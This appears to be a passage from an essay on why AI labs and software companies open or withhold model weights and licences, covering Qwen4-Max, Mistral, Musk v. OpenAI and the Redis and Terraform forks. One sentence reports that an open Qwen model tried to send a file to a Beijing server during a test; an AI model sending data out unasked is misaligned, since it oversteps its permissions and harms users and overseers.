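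Muse Spark and Qwen4-Max are both exceptions to the rule, because their makers closed them while behind competitors. Some earlier models are exceptions too. Mistral kept its first Large model closed in February 2024, when by its own account only GPT-4 ranked higher among models sold through an API. Amazon had sold its own closed models since 2023 without leading the field, and Ergo was its first open-weight model developed in-house, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

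The evidence fits the other half of the rule better, since none of these companies opened a model that was clearly ahead of everyone else's. Moonshot came closest with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat every closed model in Amazon's comparison on one coding test but was far behind the leaders on others. Being behind therefore seems to make an open release possible without making it likely. Even this conclusion rests on few cases, because only a handful of companies have ever led the field, and those that led in 2026 all sold access to their best models.

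### What the companies sell

A company's other products explain some of the exceptions. Fried (2026) observes in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give Ergo away and still profit from running it, because it earns money when customers rent its computers. Amazon designed the model to run well on its own chips. Matt Wood, who leads AI at Amazon's cloud business, told Fried that there was also a gap in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American company. The licence lets people modify Ergo and use it in commercial products, subject to rules on acceptable use.

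Mistral, a French company, offers customers independence from American and Chinese suppliers. Customers who want to run a model on their own machines need the weights, so closing its models would weaken that offer. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Mistral first let developers, security experts and government authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks, with the weights due on 27 October. Mistral published them two days late. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that the licence allows free use except by companies that sell hosted access to the model. That exception protects Mistral's income from its own hosting service but does not prevent misuse or hide the design from rivals.

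Alibaba's decision is harder to explain, because it also runs a large cloud business and made the opposite choice from Amazon two weeks earlier. Webster thinks the cloud business encouraged Alibaba to close an earlier model, the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6. Alibaba has the computers to serve customers itself, and people who come for the model may buy other services. A cloud business can therefore favour either opening or closing a model. Amazon was trying to attract users to a new model and could earn from hosting competitors' models, including Anthropic's. Alibaba's Qwen models already had users around the world, and it could try to move them to its own service.

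It is also unclear how much Alibaba reversed. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, was the first model in its top "Max" series with open weights, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. A single release hardly establishes a practice for that series. Alibaba said it would open the smaller Qwen4 models, as it had long done with smaller Qwen models. Its announcement did not mention weights for Qwen4-Max, so developers who had expected them were given no reason for their absence.

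Safety may have been a motive for withholding Qwen4-Max's weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alibaba removed training data that would improve the model's ability to attack computers, and added training to reduce the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In October, the AI company Cohere had said that a smaller, open Qwen model tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test. But Moonshot had also removed hacking material from its training data, and it did so in order to release its model's weights. Revenue is the more likely reason that Alibaba withheld its weights and Moonshot did not, because Alibaba had a larger cloud business to protect.

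### China's policy on open models

The Chinese government may also have influenced Alibaba. Webster thinks the government could stop companies from releasing weights whenever it chose, and that not stopping DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot shows it accepted the risk. Open models have spread Chinese technology abroad and put pressure on American companies' prices.

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took this as a decision in favour of open weights, but Webster concludes that the government wants AI to be open as well as secure and controllable, and has not decided how to balance these aims. He points out that Xi spoke about security and control next, and that the phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

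He doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a ban, since the state already monitors online communication closely. A serious cyberattack or a demonstration that a model could help make a pathogen would be more likely to change officials' minds. They may also believe they have time. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, American companies will probably encounter new dangers first, and Beijing can hold back the next Chinese release after seeing what happens.

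The reported tiered limits on open models are best read as proposals, like China's October 2026 proposal to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software. A proposal can still influence a company that wants to stay on good terms with its government, and Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max a month after the export ban was proposed. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the country, on 4 November, twelve days before Alibaba's announcement. This suggests that officials were not pressing every company to keep its strongest models closed.

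## Why openness promises rarely bind

Meta closed Muse Spark less than two years after Zuckerberg published his case for openness, and nobody outside the company could stop it. Organizations tend to promise openness when the promise helps them attract staff, users or donors. The drawbacks of keeping it come later, when they already have those people and their money. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that someone can make the best plan available and still have good reason to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out.

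*The Future of the Open Source Definition* (Riehle, 2023) describes this process in software. A company gives its program away to get it into customers' businesses quickly. Once the product has matured and sells reliably, the company needs goodwill less, and its investors want a return. Riehle considers the switch to a more restrictive licence "a foregone conclusion". Sutskever's 2016 email to OpenAI's founders similarly defended sharing everything as a way to recruit people in the short and possibly medium term.

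An invented example shows why this is a problem for the company too. Suppose a new company gains $30 million from promising openness, through cheaper recruitment and free testing by users. Keeping the promise will later cost it $20 million in lost sales, while breaking it will cost $5 million in lost reputation. If the company keeps its promise, it ends up $10 million ahead. But once it has the $30 million, only the later costs matter to its decision, so it breaks the promise and ends up $25 million ahead.

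Staff and users who foresee this will not believe the promise, so the company will gain nothing from making it. It would do better with a promise that would cost it more than $20 million to break. But a penalty deters only to the extent that someone is likely to impose it. If a court might award $40 million but a lawsuit has only a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected penalty is $12 million. Adding $5 million for lost reputation brings the total to $17 million, which is still too little to stop the company from breaking its promise.

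Real companies also have to keep attracting recruits and customers, and breaking a promise can drive some of them away. That gives a young company a reason to keep its word even if nobody can sue, but the reason weakens as the company becomes established.

### What could hold an organization to its word

The table lists six devices, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Device | Who can enforce it | What breaking it costs |
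|---|---|---|
| Press statement | Usually nobody | Goodwill |
| Charter with exceptions | The board or, for a charity, usually state authorities | Little, if leaders can claim that an exception applies |
| Published deadline | No court, but anyone can see that the date has passed | The credibility of later deadlines |
| Licence on copies already released | Anyone who has a copy | Holders can keep using the copies and build a rival product from them |
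| Contract | The other party | Damages or a court order, if that party sues in time |
| Law | The state | Fines or other penalties |

In August 2018, Redis assured users of its database that the licence "is BSD and will always remain BSD" (Redis, 2018). The company dropped BSD, an open-source licence with very few conditions, less than six years later. A company may also mean to commit itself to very little. When Elastic, which makes search software, announced its own licence restriction in the 2021 post *Doubling down on open, Part II*, it told users that it believed deeply in free and open products. In a legal notice at the end, Elastic warned investors that it could give "no assurance" that it would carry out its plans, including those for licensing.

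A published deadline is firmer because it leaves less to interpret. Project Zero's threat to publish after 90 days works only while software makers believe it, so the team would lose influence if it let a deadline pass without publishing. The team can still change the rule for future reports, and has done so several times.

A licence on released copies is in one way stronger than a contract, because people who already have the software or model can go on using it without suing anyone. When Meta closed Muse Spark, for example, people could still use the Llama models they had downloaded. But the licence gives them no right to the next version, whereas a contract could promise one.

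Contracts can also make a promise easier to break. Riehle explains that most companies with their own open-source program require outside contributors to sign over the rights to their work, which lets the company change the licence without asking them. In 2018 LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, warned that Redis's assurance "may not be ironclad" because such an agreement covered at least some contributions.

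Law can impose the heaviest penalties, but in these fields governments have used it more often to require secrecy than openness, as with secrecy orders on inventions. China's rule on reporting software flaws requires disclosure, but to a ministry rather than the public. Law is also a weaker restraint on a government's own promises, because the government can often change the rules that bind it.

### Musk v. OpenAI

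Elon Musk's lawsuit tested whether a founder and donor could enforce OpenAI's early promises. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million and said its leaders had committed to keeping it a nonprofit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026), his complaint also accused OpenAI of breaking a commitment to open-source its large language models. He called these commitments a "founding agreement". OpenAI answered that no formal agreement existed and that it had spent his money properly. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), it also denied promising to stay a nonprofit forever and said Musk had sued because he could not control the company.

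Two claims reached the trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, explains that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust and, if so, whether OpenAI's leaders violated it when they restructured the company and its nonprofit board lost sole control of the business. Both questions concerned the company's structure, so even a victory for Musk might not have resolved the promise to open-source its models.

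The court did not decide whether OpenAI had promised to open-source its models or had broken such a promise. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year time limit. They answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims "as untimely".

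Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the jury's finding about when the time limit expired was a factual one, supported by substantial evidence.

Musk had testified that he discovered the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that its for-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion had been public knowledge since 2019 (The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*). A time limit on suing makes openness harder to enforce, because organizations often retreat from it gradually. OpenAI, for example, withheld more with GPT-3 than with GPT-2, and still more with GPT-4. A donor who sued over GPT-2 would have had a poor case, since OpenAI eventually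 released the model, but a donor who waited until the pattern was obvious might have sued too late.

It is also unclear who can sue. The Next Web reports that the law usually lets state authorities, but not individual donors, enforce charitable trusts. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's case, and the verdict left open whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion. Researchers who had only hoped to use OpenAI's models would presumably have had an even weaker claim.

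The lawsuit did impose another kind of penalty, by making private documents public. These included Sutskever's email and, at the trial, a journal entry that Brockman wrote in November 2017. In it, according to The Next Web, he admitted that nobody could believe OpenAI's commitment to being a nonprofit if its leaders meant to turn it into a benefit corporation within months. Leaders who know that a court may make their notes public have some reason to be careful about what they promise, even if they expect to win the case.

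### Companies that restricted open-source software

These cases can be compared with those of three software companies, where misuse played no similar part. HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up computing infrastructure automatically, while Elastic makes the search program Elasticsearch and Redis makes the database of the same name. All three had released their programs under open-source licences, which let anyone use, change and redistribute the software for free, even to compete with its maker. Elastic had been as emphatic as Redis about its intentions, writing in *Doubling Down on Open* (2018), "We will remain an open source company."

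Each company later adopted a licence that restricted competitors. The companies complained that other firms, especially large cloud providers such as Amazon, were selling services based on the software without contributing enough in return. HashiCorp said it spent tens of millions of dollars a year developing its open-source products, while other vendors used them for their own commercial goals. Under its new licence, most users could continue as before, but no one could use new releases to offer a competing product.

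In each case, other people continued from the last open version under a new name. Programmers call this a fork.

| Program | Company restricts licence | Fork | Company restores an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | OpenSearch, started by Amazon | Announced August 2024 |
| Terraform | August 2023 | OpenTofu, started by a group of user companies | Each restricted release becomes open after four years |
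| Redis | March 2024 | Valkey, started by existing contributors | May 2025 |

The forks show that a licence on released copies does bind, but using the right to fork takes a lot of work. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, found that none of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before. More than 100 companies had supported a manifesto asking HashiCorp to reconsider, but the fork had only 31 regular contributors, from 11 organizations, in its first year, and employees of one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half the code added. People with an older open-weight AI model would find it even harder to keep up, because they would have to pay to train a competitive successor.

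Elastic said that it had expected a fork and that its decision "worked". Amazon had invested in its own version, customers no longer confused the two products, and Elastic felt safe to return. By this account, Elastic dropped the restriction once the reason for it was gone. Redis's return is harder to reconcile with its original reason for leaving. It returned under the AGPL, a licence it had rejected for its add-on modules in 2018 partly because the AGPL did not stop cloud providers from selling the software as a service. Either Redis no longer needed to stop them or it had decided that trying to wasn't worth it. LWN (2025) quotes a Redis developer who thought users would accept the project only under an open licence.

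Redis probably had more to lose than Elastic by staying closed. More than 700 people had contributed to Redis over fifteen years when it dropped the BSD licence (Willison, 2024), and experienced outsiders took their knowledge to Valkey. Elastic's employees wrote more than 95 per cent of the code added to Elasticsearch before and after its licence change. Elastic took three and a half years to restore an open licence, whereas Redis took about fourteen months. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they fit the idea that a promise is stronger when the people who rely on it can hurt the company by leaving.

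### Whether the restrictions paid

The financial evidence is thin. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined four public companies that had restricted their licences: MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent. Revenue kept growing after the changes, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously, Elastic's rose moderately and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four was yet profitable.

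RedMonk, an analyst firm with three of the four companies as clients, acknowledged that it could not tell what would have happened without the licence changes. The Stack's *As HashiCorp adopts the BSL* reports that HashiCorp's revenue growth was already slowing when the company restricted its licence, so the change might have been worthwhile even if it only prevented a steeper slowdown. Confluent went public after its change, so there were no earlier figures to compare, and Redis was not in the sample.

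Contributors reacted less than the public anger might suggest. *Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026) compared activity in four projects, including Terraform and MongoDB, in the year before and the year after their licences changed. Activity was mostly stable or slightly lower, and the most active outside contributors did not leave en masse. The companies' own staff did most of the work in both years. The companies therefore seem to have lost little labour by breaking the promise, though the study suggests that doing so may have stopped their communities from growing.

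Foster thinks the process usually starts when investors worried about profits press for a stricter licence. The companies talked about fairness instead. In *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), she and Matt Germonprez conclude that the companies used accusations of freeriding to justify changes they made alone. The accusations may be true, but open-source licences allow others to profit without contributing, and the companies had chosen those licences when they wanted users.

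These cases show that commercial pressure can be enough to make a company abandon even an emphatic promise of openness. But when an AI company withheld a model or a journal withheld a method, a real danger of misuse could also have been enough, so these cases don't establish that commercial pressure was the cause there. The software companies also kept publishing their source code, so anyone could still study how the programs worked. They limited what rivals could sell, much as Mistral did with Large 4, whereas OpenAI withheld technical knowledge when it left the details out of its GPT-4 report.

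Riehle argues that a company is free to change its strategy and that anyone who depends on software controlled by one company should expect that "payday will come". His advice is prudent, but it doesn't excuse a company that promised its software would "always" be open. If nobody should believe such promises, honest companies also lose the benefit of making them.

### Conditions written in advance

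A binding promise of openness could be dangerous. An AI company that had bound itself in 2015 to release every model it ever made would have had to release one that could help people build biological weapons. Redis, by contrast, could have kept its licence open forever without putting anyone at risk.

The invented company's technology might also be dangerous. If there is a 10 per cent chance that releasing it would do $200 million of harm, an unconditional promise that the company could not break would still earn it $10 million, but the expected harm would be $20 million, most of which would probably fall on other people. A promise that let the company withhold the technology only when it was dangerous would keep the company open 90 per cent of the time. If the benefit and cost of openness each fell by a tenth, to $27 million and $18 million, the company would gain $9 million and the harm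 would not occur.

This works only if the company can't claim danger whenever openness becomes expensive. The promise has to state in advance what would justify secrecy, who decides, what evidence they must publish and when the restriction ends. Under HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023), each release automatically becomes open source four years after publication, so nobody has to decide when the restriction ends. A fixed date suits a database or a cloud tool, which loses commercial value with age, but it would be a poor rule for a method of making a virus more contagious, which could be just as dangerous four years later.

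Dangers like that need a judge who can examine the evidence independently. In the botulinum case, the researchers who kept the sequence secret also controlled the evidence that could end the secrecy. Zuckerberg decided to let Meta's independent board approve safety criteria for releases, which is a step towards an outside check, although the board is still Meta's own. Riehle suggests a more independent arrangement for open-source software, in which a foundation would certify companies' good behaviour and could withdraw the certificate.

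Publishing the evidence may itself be hazardous, but a judge can usually explain a decision without giving the details an attacker would need. No list of conditions will cover every danger, so a promise could permit a short delay for any serious new risk. The delay would end unless the judge extended it and explained why. Judges would still sometimes make mistakes, keeping harmless work secret out of caution or allowing the release of dangerous work out of leniency.

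A company can also ignore a judge whose decisions have no force, so the conditions need to be in a contract or required by law. Companies are most likely to accept such terms when they need something in return. OpenAI needed approval from California's attorney general for its 2025 restructuring, and he obtained safety conditions in exchange. Donors have similar leverage before they hand over their money. A donor who cares about openness could write the conditions into the grant and pay it in yearly instalments, so that the organization would lose the remaining payments if it broke its word.
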